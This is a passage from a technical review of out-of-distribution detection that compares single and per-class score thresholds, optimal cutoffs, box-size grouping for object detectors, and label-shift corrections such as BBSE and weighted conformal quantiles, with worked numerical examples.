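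The ImageNet classes were also not truly rare, since the network had trained on many of their images. When Octadion and colleagues distorted the weight rows by about as much as rarity distorts them in the plant data, the gain disappeared. On iNaturalist-2018, a collection of 8,142 species, the predicted offsets were so poor that the procedure set λ to 0, which left the single threshold unchanged.

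### From prediction sets to rejection

Any guaranteed lower bound on a class's coverage also holds for its acceptance rate under rule C, because the acceptance rate is at least the coverage. Improving coverage may raise the acceptance rate by less, however, because an image that fails its own class's cutoff may pass another's. For example, a plant species with 50% coverage can already have an acceptance rate near 100% if its images pass the cutoffs of similar species.

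The scores are a bigger obstacle. With the ImageNet cutoff of 0.9657 on one minus the class probability, rule C would reject an image only if no class reached a probability of 3.4%, so it would accept any outlier that the classifier labels with some confidence. An operator would have to repeat the procedure with a score such as the Mahalanobis distance. That distance has no upper limit, so there would be no maximum value to substitute for an infinite cutoff when mixing thresholds. Octadion and colleagues tested PCC only with scores built from class probabilities, and even among those the gain ranged from 1.0 to 6.6 points.

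Clustering has an extra benefit under rule C, where a single cutoff that is too high by chance lets outliers through. A few cutoffs estimated from large groups vary much less than 1,000 cutoffs estimated from small samples.

Clustering and PCC also work with rule A. For clustering, the operator groups predicted classes by their OOD scores on one part of the validation data and sets the cutoffs on the other, which guarantees an acceptance rate of 1 − α within each group. For PCC, the detector subtracts the predicted class's offset from S(x) and compares the result with a single quantile, which keeps the overall acceptance rate at 1 − α or more. Nobody has shown that a classifier's weights predict these offsets well for the energy or Mahalanobis score.

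### How many test examples reveal a difference?

Rare classes also have few test images, which limits what anyone can measure. Octadion and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with fewer test images per class. The gain from PCC shrank steadily, and its confidence interval began to include zero somewhere between 75 and 35 images. The oracle's gain also shrank and was gone at three images. They conclude that below about 35 test images per class, no method can be shown to improve worst-class coverage, so a null result there is weak evidence about the method.

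Common benchmarks fall far short of this. The median class has three held-out images in the plant data and two in iNaturalist-2018. With two images, measured coverage can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the lowest coverage among the 8,142 classes is almost certainly 0% for every method. Among the 98 plant species with at least 75 test images, PCC did show a gain of 1.9 points (interval 1.0 to 2.8).

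Even with more images, the lowest measured rate understates the lowest true coverage. The main ImageNet experiment had about 76 test images per class. If all 300 classes had a true coverage of exactly 90%, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 79%. In the first split, the lowest rate was 65.8% with the single threshold, 69.1% with PCC and 79.2% with the oracle. The oracle's result is therefore about what we would expect if every class had the same true coverage.

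The same caution applies to a detector with a 95% target. If there are 100 classes with 35 test images each, and the true acceptance rate is 95% for every class, the worst class will usually show five or six false alarms, a measured acceptance rate of 86% or 83%. An operator needs at least 59 test images from a class to show with 95% confidence that the detector accepts at least 95% of that class, and with 59 images there can be no false alarms. A class with a true acceptance rate of 99% passes this 59-image test only 55% of the time.

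Octadion and colleagues pool smaller classes of similar frequency until each group has at least 200 test images. This gives a usable estimate for the group, but the average can look acceptable even when one class does poorly.

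## How do per-class thresholds change the number of outliers missed?

The acceptance guarantee covers only in-distribution inputs. Even random scores satisfy it in every class while letting 95% of outliers through. Better scores often catch more outliers, but *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better detection than chance without assumptions about which outliers are relevant.

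The per-class thresholds in this section follow rule A, so each outlier's score is compared with the cutoff for its predicted class. Whether these thresholds catch more outliers than a single threshold therefore depends on the outliers' scores and predicted classes.

### An example with two classes

Let classes A and B be equally common, with normally distributed scores that have a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 2. Outliers have a mean score of 4 and the same spread, and the classifier assigns half of them to each class. It labels all ID inputs correctly. Each of the following pairs of cutoffs accepts 95% of ID inputs overall:

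| | Cutoff for A | Cutoff for B | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Outliers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 3.28 | 3.28 | 99.9% | 90.1% | 76.3% |
| Equal acceptance | 1.645 | 3.645 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Best pair | 2.18 | 3.37 | 98.6% | 91.4% | 85.1% |

The single threshold is far too high for class A. An outlier labelled A with a score of 3 is still accepted, even though it lies three standard deviations above the class mean. With equal acceptance, the detector catches 99.1% of the outliers labelled A instead of 76.3%. It catches only 63.9% of those labelled B, down from 76.3%, because the threshold for B is higher. Overall, the share of outliers caught rises by about 5 percentage points.

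Equal acceptance rates across classes don't produce equal rates of missed outliers. Here the detector misses 1% of the outliers labelled A and 36% of those labelled B.

### How to find the best pair

Lowering a cutoff slightly makes the detector reject a few more inputs. Some of these are outliers and some are ID inputs, in proportion to the two densities at the cutoff. For a score s, the density of outliers divided by the density of ID inputs is

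exp(4s − 8) in class A and exp(2s − 6) in class B.

At the equal-acceptance cutoffs, this likelihood ratio is 0.24 in class A and 3.6 in class B. The last false alarms in class A therefore bring in few outliers, while the same number of extra false alarms in class B would bring in about 15 times as many. The operator gains by raising the cutoff for A and lowering the one for B until the ratios are equal. With cutoffs a and b, this means 4a − 8 = 2b − 6, or b = 2a − 1. The overall false alarm rate of 5% adds the condition

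(1 − Φ(a)) + (1 − Φ(2a − 3)) = 0.10,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The solution is a = 2.18 and b = 3.37, and the ratio is 2.1 at both cutoffs.

In general, let class j receive a share πⱼ of the ID inputs and a share qⱼ of the outliers, and let fⱼ and gⱼ be the densities of their scores. The best cutoffs satisfy

qⱼ gⱼ(τⱼ) / (πⱼ fⱼ(τⱼ)) = λ

with the same λ for every class, provided that the ratio rises with the score.

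This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. If another rule has the same false alarm rate as the likelihood-ratio rule, then the inputs that only the likelihood-ratio rule rejects and the inputs that only the other rule rejects contain equal shares of the ID inputs. The first set has ratios above λ and the second has ratios of at most λ, so the first set contains at least as large a share of the outliers.

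Per-class cutoffs can thus help by making the scores of different classes comparable, but requiring equal acceptance lowers detection, here by 3.6 points. An operator can't easily avoid that loss, because equal acceptance needs only ID data, while the best pair depends on qⱼ and gⱼ, which describe outliers that have not arrived yet.

Statisticians face a similar choice between pooled and separate analyses when they run thousands of tests at once. In *Simultaneous inference*, Efron (2008) analyses brain scans that compare six dyslexic children with six others at 15,443 locations. A single analysis with a target false discovery rate of 10% flagged 198 locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses flagged 281 locations in the front half and none in the back. Pooling had made the test too sensitive in the back half and not sensitive enough in the front.

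Efron also uses the local false discovery rate, the probability that a case with a given test value is a false alarm. The best pair of cutoffs makes this probability the same in both classes for inputs exactly at the cutoff. With one outlier for every ten ID inputs, such an input has a 17% chance of being an outlier. Under equal acceptance, the chance is 2% in class A and 27% in class B. Cai and Sun, in *Simultaneous Testing of Grouped Hypotheses*, show that a rule that uses the groups optimally improves on both pooled and separate analyses, as the best pair does here.

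### Results for seven classifiers

Besides the acceptance rates, Guarrera and colleagues measured how many outliers their seven classifiers missed with each kind of threshold. The table gives the average missed detection rate over up to 19 sets of outliers, in percent, first with a single threshold and then with per-class thresholds:

| Classifier | Softmax | Max-logit | Nearest neighbours | One-class SVM | Mahalanobis |
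|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet | 57 → 57 | 39 → 42 | 35 → 38 | 37 → 41 | 45 → 47 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet | 54 → 54 | 39 → 39 | 32 → 34 | 35 → 37 | 51 → 52 |
| SVHN WideResNet | 9 → 9 | 8 → 8 | 6 → 6 | 14 → 8 | 6 → 4 |
| GTSRB AlexNet | 50 → 40 | 33 → 35 | 49 → 61 | 83 → 66 | 75 → 71 |
| CIFAR-100 WideResNet | 79 → 77 | 73 → 71 | 77 → 71 | 77 → 76 | 70 → 67 |
| CIFAR-100 DenseNet | 77 → 75 | 72 → 69 | 81 → 74 | 79 → 76 | 69 → 68 |
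| ImageNet DenseNet | 64 → 70 | 57 → 65 | – | – | – |

The energy score gave almost the same results as max-logit, and ODIN's results changed by at most one point. Over all 45 combinations of classifier and detector, per-class thresholds missed fewer outliers in 18, more in 15 and the same share in 12. For one classifier on the GTSRB traffic signs, per-class thresholds led to a gain of 17 points with one detector and a loss of 12 points with another.

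Guarrera and colleagues call the loss on CIFAR-10 slight and well worth the more even acceptance rates. The loss on ImageNet is harder to dismiss, because the missed detection rate rises from 57% to 65%, or about one more outlier missed in every twelve. A higher overall acceptance rate is unlikely to be the reason. The almost equal acceptance rates across classes suggest that the per-class cutoffs came from the test images. If so, rounding made them accept about one percentage point less than the single threshold on ImageNet, which should have lowered the missed detection rate.

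With the softmax score on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the single threshold and the per-class thresholds both missed 57% of outliers on average, but the share rose on some sets and fell on others. Per-class thresholds lowered it from 52% to 46% on one set of resized scenes and raised it from 61% to 68% on drawn anime faces. With max-logit, they raised the missed share on 18 of the 19 sets and left it the same on the other. The missed share varied much more between outlier sets than between threshold methods, with the single threshold missing from 9% to 62% of outliers.

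Some of the outliers apparently belong to known classes. The researchers removed cats, dogs and horses from two sets, but in PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they removed them only from the photographs. A cartoon dog therefore counts as an outlier for a classifier trained to recognize dogs, and the results mix unknown objects with known objects in an unfamiliar style.

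Guarrera and colleagues offer another argument for per-class thresholds. Using max-logit on the CIFAR-100 WideResNet, they shifted the single threshold at random by up to half the distance to the strictest or the loosest per-class threshold. The shifted threshold often missed more outliers than the per-class thresholds did. But they did not account for false alarms, and a looser threshold raises fewer of these while missing more outliers. They also did not base the shifts on sampling error, which is smaller for a single threshold than for per-class thresholds, and they left the per-class thresholds unshifted.

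### When most outliers land in one class

Outliers rarely spread evenly over the classes. When Guarrera and colleagues ran a CIFAR-100 classifier on the house numbers in SVHN, it assigned most of them to one of its 100 classes. That class's cutoff therefore largely determines how many house numbers the detector misses.

Shared features help to explain the pattern. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) found that outliers activated the internal features characteristic of the class the classifier assigned them to, though more weakly than true members of that class did, and hardly activated those of other classes. Images of one kind, such as house numbers, are likely to partly match the same class's features and so be assigned to that class.

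Guarrera and colleagues see this concentration as another reason to use per-class thresholds, but it can also make those thresholds miss more outliers. In the example with classes A and B, the single threshold catches 76.3% of outliers whichever class they are assigned to. Equal acceptance catches 99.1% if they are all assigned to class A, but only 63.9% if they are all assigned to class B. It catches more than the single threshold only if more than about 35% of the outliers are assigned to A, the class with the stricter cutoff. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, per-class thresholds missed more house numbers than the single threshold with all seven detectors. With nearest neighbours, for example, they missed 34% instead of 25%. The network probably assigned the house numbers to classes with loose cutoffs, but the published figures don't show which classes it chose.

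Sampling error in the cutoffs also affects the missed detection rate more when the outliers are concentrated in a few classes. Suppose that all outliers land in class B and that its cutoff is the 96th of 100 validation scores. The missed detection rate then has a standard deviation of about 8 points across validation sets. If the outliers were spread over 100 such classes, the errors would largely cancel, and the standard deviation would be about 0.8 points.

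The study of tissue images with known anomalies, mentioned earlier, shows this trade-off. The images are of mouse liver, and the researchers held out two other kinds of anomaly, dying cells and staining or processing artifacts, as outliers. With the Mahalanobis score, per-class thresholds reduced the share of known anomalies flagged as unknown from 28.1% to 3.6%, but raised the share of unknown anomalies mistaken for known ones from 0.7% to 10.5%.

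The single and per-class thresholds had different acceptance targets, so the switch to per-class thresholds explains only part of this change. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* set the target at 98.6% for the single threshold and 99.6% for the per-class ones, in each case to limit the anomalies mistaken for healthy tissue. With max-logit, both targets were 99.8%. In that case, per-class thresholds reduced the share of unknown anomalies missed from 46.6% to 40.7%, but raised the share of known anomalies flagged as unknown from 2.1% to 2.8%.

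The researchers prefer per-class thresholds for the Mahalanobis score because known anomalies are probably more common than unknown ones. Their error rates support this choice. If all wrong labels are equally bad, per-class thresholds cause fewer errors on anomalous tissue unless unknown anomalies outnumber known ones by about 2.5 to 1.

### Groups based on box size

The same reasoning applies to groups other than classes. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the object a label. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, observe that the scores of familiar objects depend on the size of the box and on whether it touches the image border. Their method, PLUM, compares each box only with familiar boxes that are alike in both respects:

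1. Average the network's features inside the box, using the last layer before those built specifically for the known classes, and scale the result to length one.
2. Compute its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.
3. Assign the box to one of eight groups, defined by four size levels and by contact with the border.
4. Subtract the part of the score that a straight line in the logarithm of the box's area predicts within that group.
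5. Compute the conformal p-value of the remaining score among reference boxes from the same group, and reject the box if it is at most α.

A simple case from the paper shows why separate thresholds can help. Half of the boxes are small and half are large. Familiar objects have a mean distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, the mean for outliers is 2 higher in each group, and all standard deviations are 1. A single threshold must be 11.28 to accept 95% of familiar objects. It rejects 10% of those in small boxes and almost none in large boxes, but it misses almost every outlier in a large box. FPR95, the share of outliers missed at this acceptance rate, is 61.8% with the single threshold and 36.1% with separate ones.

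The AUROC rises from 71% to 92%. Half of all pairs of a familiar object and an outlier have boxes of the same size, and the outlier scores higher in 92.1% of them. In a quarter of pairs, the outlier is in a small box and the familiar object in a large one, so the outlier nearly always scores higher. In the last quarter, the sizes are the other way round and it almost never does. With one ranking for all boxes, the AUROC is therefore

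½ × 0.921 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.711.

Comparing objects only with others of the same size gives 0.921. Accepting the same fraction of familiar objects in both groups is also the best choice here, because outliers are equally common in both groups and lie equally far from the familiar objects, so the likelihood ratios at the two cutoffs are equal.

On real images, Lee, Park and Kang kept the distance fixed and changed only the groups. They used the detector Faster R-CNN, trained either on PASCAL-VOC, which has photographs of everyday objects, or on the driving scenes of BDD100K. The outliers came from two other photo collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages. The last two columns give the lowest and highest false alarm rate among the eight groups, for a target of 5%:

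| Boxes compared | AUROC: VOC | AUROC: BDD | FPR95: VOC | FPR95: BDD | False alarms: VOC | False alarms: BDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 74.2% | 94.4% | 80.2% | 38.8% | 0.05–20.1% | 0.0–36.6% |
| Same size | 91.8% | 96.2% | 40.7% | 19.3% | 2.5–6.3% | 3.4–36.2% |
| Same size and border contact | 91.8% | 95.9% | 41.1% | 22.0% | 0.8–7.4% | 2.6–5.3% |
| Full PLUM | 93.0% | 96.3% | 36.7% | 19.1% | 0.8–7.5% | 2.6–5.8% |

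Grouping by size halved the missed detection rate on both datasets. Adding border contact was necessary to control false alarms on BDD100K, but it raised the missed detection rate there from 19.3% to 22.0%. The straight-line correction offset this increase.

With another detector, Deformable DETR, the full method did worse on BDD100K than a single ranking of all boxes. AUROC fell from 95.8% to 94.4%, and FPR95 rose from 24.6% to 28.3%. Only 2.7% of the familiar boxes touched the border, compared with 31.7% of the outliers from MS-COCO and 33.8% of those from OpenImages. Touching the border was therefore evidence of an outlier, and the full method discarded that evidence by comparing border boxes only with each other. In the formula for the best cutoffs, qⱼ/πⱼ is about 12 for the border boxes, so their cutoff should be much stricter than the one equal acceptance gives. The same problem arises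 for a class that receives many outliers but few familiar inputs.

Ranking scores within groups cannot add information that the scores lack. On PASCAL-VOC, applying PLUM's ranking to distances computed from the logits lowered the AUROC from 78.0% to 76.9%. With both the earlier layer and ranking within groups, PLUM had an AUROC of 91.5% to 97.5% on the four combinations of training data and outliers, the highest among the compared methods that use no external model. Its FPR95 ranged from 13.9% to 44.2% and was the lowest in two of the four.

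The result for PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages as the source of outliers needs some caution, because PLUM partly detects which collection an image came from as well as the unknown object. It separated the two collections with an AUROC of 73.5% even on background boxes that contained no object.

### A threshold for each input

A per-class threshold depends on the input only through its predicted class. The theoretically best threshold can differ for every input, as Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show for a system that should reject both outliers and ID inputs it would probably mislabel. Let r(x) be the density of outliers at x divided by the density of ID inputs, and let c_in and c_out be constants that reflect the costs of rejecting an ID input and of accepting an outlier. The best rule rejects x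 when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − maxₖ p(k | x)) + c_out · r(x) > c_in.

With both constants at 0.2, an input needs a top class probability of at least 67% to pass where outliers never occur (r(x) = 0), and at least 83% where outliers are half as dense as ID inputs. Where outliers are denser than ID inputs, the system rejects the input however confident the classifier is. When c_in and c_out sum to one, the first term disappears and only the density ratio matters. The best pair of cutoffs for classes A and B follows the same principle, but uses only the score and the predicted class instead of the whole input.

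In practice r(x) is unknown, so Narasimhan and colleagues replace it with an existing OOD score or estimate it from unlabelled data that contain some outliers. The rule's quality depends on how accurate that estimate is.

No choice of cutoffs for the softmax score can replace r(x). Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in an earlier version of the paper, consider inputs for which all known classes are equally likely. With ten known classes, the top probability is 10% for every such input, however likely it is to belong to an unknown class. A single threshold on that probability either accepts or rejects them all. Per-class thresholds can separate them only by how the classifier happens to break the tie.

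## Does the guarantee survive a change in class frequencies?

The quantile rule requires deployed ID inputs to follow the same distribution as the validation inputs, including the same mix of classes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia classifier trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show the disease. In January, it classifies 5% of patients as having pneumonia. The disease looks the same on an X-ray as before, but more people have it.

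This is an example of label shift. Let πⱼ be the share of class j among the validation inputs and ρⱼ its share among deployed ID inputs. Under label shift the two can differ, while the inputs within each class keep their distribution:

p_deployed(x | y = j) = p_validation(x | y = j) for every class j.

Lipton and colleagues also require that every class seen in deployment appears in the earlier data. They consider it reasonable to assume that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same when the class causes the input's appearance, as a disease causes symptoms. This assumption would fail if a hospital bought a new X-ray machine that changed how its images look.

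The OOD score and the predicted class depend only on the input, so within each true class their distributions stay the same too. If the classifier mistakes 20% of dogs for cats before the shift, it still mistakes 20% of them afterwards, but dogs now make up a different share of the inputs.

### A single threshold follows the mix

With a single threshold τ, the share Fⱼ(τ) of class j that the detector accepts does not change under label shift. The overall acceptance rate becomes

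ρ₁F₁(τ) + ρ₂F₂(τ) + … + ρ_K F_K(τ).

When class frequencies change, the overall acceptance rate becomes the average of the class rates weighted by the new frequencies, so it can lie anywhere between the lowest and highest class rates. In the earlier example, a threshold of 2.0 accepted 97.7% of class A, which made up 80% of the inputs, and 84.1% of class B. If the two classes swap frequencies, overall acceptance falls from 95% to 86.8%, and false alarms rise from 50 to about 130 per 1,000 ID inputs.

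Guarrera and colleagues simulated changes in class frequencies with the CIFAR-10 WideResNet. They drew two random class mixes, set a single threshold for 5% false alarms on the first, and computed the false alarm rate on the second. They repeated this 10,000 or 100,000 times (their paper gives both numbers) and plotted the false alarm rate against the Euclidean distance between the two mixes' class frequencies. The rates spread further from 5% as the distance grew, with deviations of about one percentage point.

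A short calculation gives a similar figure. If all class mixes are equally likely, as in the simulation, the overall acceptance rate differs between two random mixes by about σ√(2/(K + 1)), where K is the number of classes and σ is the standard deviation of their acceptance rates. With ten classes and the reported σ of 1.89 points, this is 0.8 points. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes it would be only 0.2 points, even though σ is larger, because the differences between so many classes mostly cancel.

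Random mixes are a mild test, because the distance between two of them is typically about 0.4 for ten classes, while the largest possible distance is 1.41, when all inputs move from one class to another. Real traffic can concentrate on a few classes. For example, an ImageNet classifier at an aquarium would mostly receive images of fish, so its false alarm rate would depend on the rates for those classes. Per-class rates on ImageNet ranged from 0% to 27.1%. Guarrera and colleagues add that an attacker could flood the system with inputs from a class that raises many false alarms, so that real outliers get less attention.

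In a second experiment, they multiplied the number of test images in each class by a random factor between 1 and 10, repeated this 1,000 times, and recorded the acceptance rate for each predicted class. With a single threshold, the rates differed between classes and, within each class, between repetitions. With per-class thresholds, the rates stayed almost constant at 95%.

This second result is weaker evidence than it looks. If the thresholds had stayed fixed, the rate within a predicted class could vary only through resampling and changes in the share of mislabelled images, and both would affect the rates under per-class thresholds as well as under a single one. The pattern makes more sense if Guarrera and colleagues recomputed the thresholds for every mix. A single threshold then moves with the mix, while per-class thresholds accept 95% of each predicted class by construction. An operator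 who keeps using thresholds set before the mix changed does not have that guarantee.

### Thresholds that protect every true class

Suppose that the detector accepts at least a share 1 − α of every true class. Then for any class frequencies,

P(accept) = Σⱼ ρⱼ · P(accept | true class j) ≥ Σⱼ ρⱼ · (1 − α) = 1 − α,

because the frequencies sum to one. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, use this argument for prediction sets with a separate cutoff for each label. It carries over to rule C, which accepts an input that passes the cutoff of at least one class.

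The operator doesn't need to know the new frequencies, even if they change every hour. The validation set doesn't have to match the deployed mix either, so an operator can collect 200 images of each class even if one class is a hundred times as common as another in use. But the argument requires the same α for every class. If the detector accepts 99% of one class and 90% of another, the overall rate again depends on the mix.

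Chance differences between the cutoffs also matter more after a shift. With 100 classes and 100 examples each, the worst class typically has an acceptance rate of about 88%. When all classes are equally common, these differences largely cancel in the overall rate, but if most inputs come from the worst class, the overall rate falls towards 88%. Using the high-confidence ranks that cover all classes at once prevents this.

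Rule B, which computes its cutoffs by true class but applies them by predicted class, keeps a weaker guarantee. After class frequencies change, its false alarm rate is still at most α plus the classifier's error rate, but that error rate is now the one for the new class mix, which may be higher.

### Thresholds by predicted class

Rule A guarantees an acceptance rate for each predicted class. A predicted class contains correctly classified inputs and inputs misclassified from other classes, and their proportions change when the class frequencies change.

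Suppose that a classifier labels 98% of cats and 80% of dogs correctly, and that half of the validation inputs are cats. The operator sets one cutoff for each predicted class so that the detector accepts 95% of it. Mislabelled inputs tend to have high scores, and the detector accepts 75% of them. The acceptance rates for correctly labelled inputs follow from these numbers. Of 590 inputs labelled "cat", the detector accepts 560.5, including 75 of the 100 mislabelled dogs, so it must accept 485.5 of the 490 correctly labelled cats, or 99.1%. The table shows how many inputs per 1,000 fall into each group before and after dogs become 90% of the inputs:

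| | Acceptance rate | Half are dogs | 90% are dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats labelled "cat" | 99.1% | 490 | 98 |
| Dogs labelled "cat" | 75.0% | 100 | 180 |
| Dogs labelled "dog" | 95.5% | 400 | 720 |
| Cats labelled "dog" | 75.0% | 10 | 2 |

The acceptance rates within these four groups stay fixed under label shift. The rates for larger groups are averages of them, with these results:

| Acceptance rate among | Half are dogs | 90% are dogs |
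|---|---|---|
| True cats | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| True dogs | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Inputs labelled "cat" | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| Inputs labelled "dog" | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| All inputs | 95.0% | 92.1% |

Before the shift, the lower acceptance rate for dogs is not visible in the rate for either predicted class. After the shift, false alarms rise from 50 to 79 per 1,000 inputs. The detector now rejects about one in six inputs labelled "cat", because nearly two thirds of the inputs with that label are dogs. If cats disappeared, every input labelled "cat" would be a dog, and the detector would accept only 75% of them.

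After the shift, the detector rejects 46 inputs labelled "cat", 45 of which are mislabelled dogs. Still, an operator who planned to review 5% of familiar inputs must now review almost 8%.

The problem is hard to see when the classifier is accurate, because predicted and true classes are then nearly the same. If the classifier labelled 99.8% of both animals correctly and nothing else changed, acceptance among inputs labelled "cat" would fall only from 95% to 94.7%. With 98% accuracy for both, it would fall to 92.2%. But if cats made up only 1% of the inputs at that same 98% accuracy, about two thirds of the inputs labelled "cat" would be dogs, and acceptance would drop to 82%. A test on an accurate classifier with equally common classes would not reveal this drop.

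The shift can also exist from the first day of deployment. Lipton and colleagues point out that developers often train vision systems on equally common classes, although real frequencies are seldom equal. If the validation set is also balanced, rule A's cutoffs are set for the wrong mix.

### Estimating the new frequencies

Label shift is hard to notice one input at a time because each input still looks familiar. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of decision systems built on language models, tested several ways to detect it in a stream of inputs. Signals based on the model's confidence or internal representations raised an alarm in at most 1% of shifted streams. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts of predicted labels with the expected counts, detected 95% and 99% of the strongest shifts for two models, after about 36 inputs. It detected 80% and 86% of shifts half as strong. It also raised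 false alarms in 6% and 10% of unshifted streams, more than the intended 5%.

Predicted labels also make it possible to estimate the new frequencies, without labels for any deployed input. Simply counting predictions gives the wrong answer. After the shift in the example, 27.8% of inputs have the label "cat", but only 10% are cats. Lipton and colleagues correct for this with Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), which uses the classifier's known error rates. If c is the new share of cats, then

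0.98 · c + 0.20 · (1 − c) = 0.278,

and solving for c gives 0.10. With K classes there are K such equations, one for each predicted label. The coefficients come from the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each label to each true class. The operator measures it on labelled validation data and solves the equations for the frequencies ρⱼ.

The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, but the mix of labels it predicts must differ from class to class. The estimate of c divides by 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78, so errors in the observed share of predictions become somewhat larger in the estimate. With 1,000 deployed inputs, the standard error of c is about 1.8 percentage points, even if the confusion matrix is known exactly. If the classifier labeled 60% of cats and 50% of dogs as "cat", the divisor would be 0.10 and the standard error about 16 points. If it used that label equally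 often for both, the divisor would be zero and c could not be estimated from any amount of data.

Noise can also make the estimated frequency of a rare class negative, in which case Lipton and colleagues set it to zero. They warn that correcting for a shift can do harm when none has happened, and suggest estimating new frequencies only after a test has detected one.

### Weighted quantiles

Once the new frequencies are known, the operator can recompute the threshold from the old validation scores. Each score gets the weight wⱼ = ρⱼ/πⱼ of its true class, so a class that has become twice as common counts double. The new threshold is the smallest validation score s for which

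total weight of scores ≤ s is at least (1 − α) · (total weight of all scores + w_max).

Here w_max is the largest class weight. It accounts for the new input, as the "+1" does in the ordinary rule. When all weights equal one, the formula gives the ordinary rank. Podkopaev and Ramdas use the weight of the label they are testing. With a single-threshold OOD detector, the label is unknown, but using the largest weight gives the highest threshold, which is safe for every class.

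In the example where classes A and B swap frequencies, the weights are 0.25 for A and 4 for B. With a large validation set, the threshold rises from 2.0 to about 2.55, which restores overall acceptance to 95%. The acceptance rates of the two classes are still unequal, at 99.5% for A and 93.9% for B, so the operator would have to repeat the correction after the next shift.

Reweighting also makes the overall acceptance rate vary more between validation sets, because only 200 of the 1,000 validation scores come from class B and these now determine most of the result. The rate's standard deviation is about 1.4 points, compared with 0.7 before the shift.

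The same weights repair rule A if the operator applies them within each predicted class. This requires true labels for the validation inputs, which rule A otherwise does not need. To accept 95% of the 278 inputs labelled "cat" in the example, the detector then has to accept at least 166 of the 180 mislabelled dogs among them, up from 135, and the looser cutoff also lets more outliers through.

Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that weighted quantiles keep the average guarantee for any sample size if the weights are exact. With estimated weights, they prove it only in the limit of large samples, under some further conditions. They tested the method on wine quality data, changing the three classes' shares from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Ordinary prediction sets contained the true label clearly less often than intended. Sets with the correct weights came close to the target, and those with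 weights estimated by BBSE fell slightly short.

The shortfall grows when data are scarce. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, aimed for 90% coverage with 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled examples. Coverage fell significantly below the target, although the estimated weights were right on average. They therefore replace the single estimate with a region of plausible weights. They put a confidence interval around each entry of the confusion matrix and each predicted-label frequency, and keep every set of weights compatible with all the intervals. The region contains the true weights with a chosen probability at any sample size.

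An operator could compute the threshold for all weights in the region and use the highest one. In the example with 1,000 deployed inputs, a 95% interval for the share of cats runs from about 6% to 14%, so the operator would use the highest threshold for any share in that range.

*Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) estimates the weights for its weighted quantiles with BBSE, a regularised variant of BBSE, or maximum likelihood. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that maximum likelihood tends to work better in practice once the classifier's probabilities have been adjusted, but that its theory requires exactly calibrated probabilities, which are hard to guarantee.

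### Outliers in the stream

All these estimates assume that every input in deployment belongs to a known class. BBSE therefore counts outliers as members of the classes the classifier assigns them to.

Suppose that 10% of the stream are outliers, that the classifier labels them all "cat", and that 10% of the ID inputs are cats as before. The share of inputs labelled "cat" is then

0.9 · 0.278 + 0.1 = 0.350,

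and BBSE estimates that 19% of inputs are cats, nearly twice the true share among ID inputs. If the classifier labels all the outliers "dog" instead, the estimate is 6%. The error can be large because outliers of one kind often land in a single class, as the house numbers did with the CIFAR-100 classifier. It also carries over to the weights. If dogs have higher OOD scores than cats, overestimating the share of cats makes the new threshold too low, and the detector rejects too many familiar inputs.

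Counting only the inputs that the detector accepts reduces the error. Under label shift, the probability that a cat is both accepted and labelled "cat" stays the same as long as the cutoffs are unchanged, so the equations still hold with these probabilities in the confusion matrix. If the detector misses 25% of the outliers, the estimated share of cats falls from 19% to 12.5%, though the missed outliers still distort this estimate.

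*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) defines the combined problem, in which the known classes change frequency but keep their appearance, and the deployed data may contain one new class that was absent from the training data. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) uses the same setting and estimates the frequencies of all classes, including the new one.

In *Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference*, Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025) treat all outliers as one extra class and combine an ordinary classifier with one that separates ID from OOD inputs. They estimate the class frequencies by maximum likelihood, repeatedly using the current frequencies to compute each input's class probabilities and then averaging these probabilities to update the frequencies. Finally, they correct the estimated share of outliers for errors in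 the ID/OOD classifier.

Equal acceptance rates make this share easier to estimate. If the detector accepts 95% of every true class and misses 25% of outliers, and r is the share of ID inputs in the stream, then the detector accepts a share

0.95 · r + 0.25 · (1 − r)

of all inputs, whatever the mix of known classes. An observed rate of 88% means that r is 90%. With unequal class rates, the 0.95 would itself change with the mix, and the operator could not tell a wave of outliers from a rise in a class that the detector often rejects.

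The calculation still needs the missed detection rate for outliers that nobody has identified yet. If 10% of the inputs are outliers and the detector misses 60% of them, it accepts 91.5% of the stream. An operator who assumes a missed detection rate of 25% would then conclude that only 5% of the inputs are outliers.

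## What happens when the inputs within a class change?

A detector that accepts 95% of every true class keeps doing so under label shift because the inputs within each class look the same as before. Under within-class shift, they don't. Fog, a new camera or a different group of users, for example, can change how dogs look in the pictures and therefore change the distribution of their scores. The cutoff for dogs still comes from the old scores, so the detector may no longer accept 95% of dogs.

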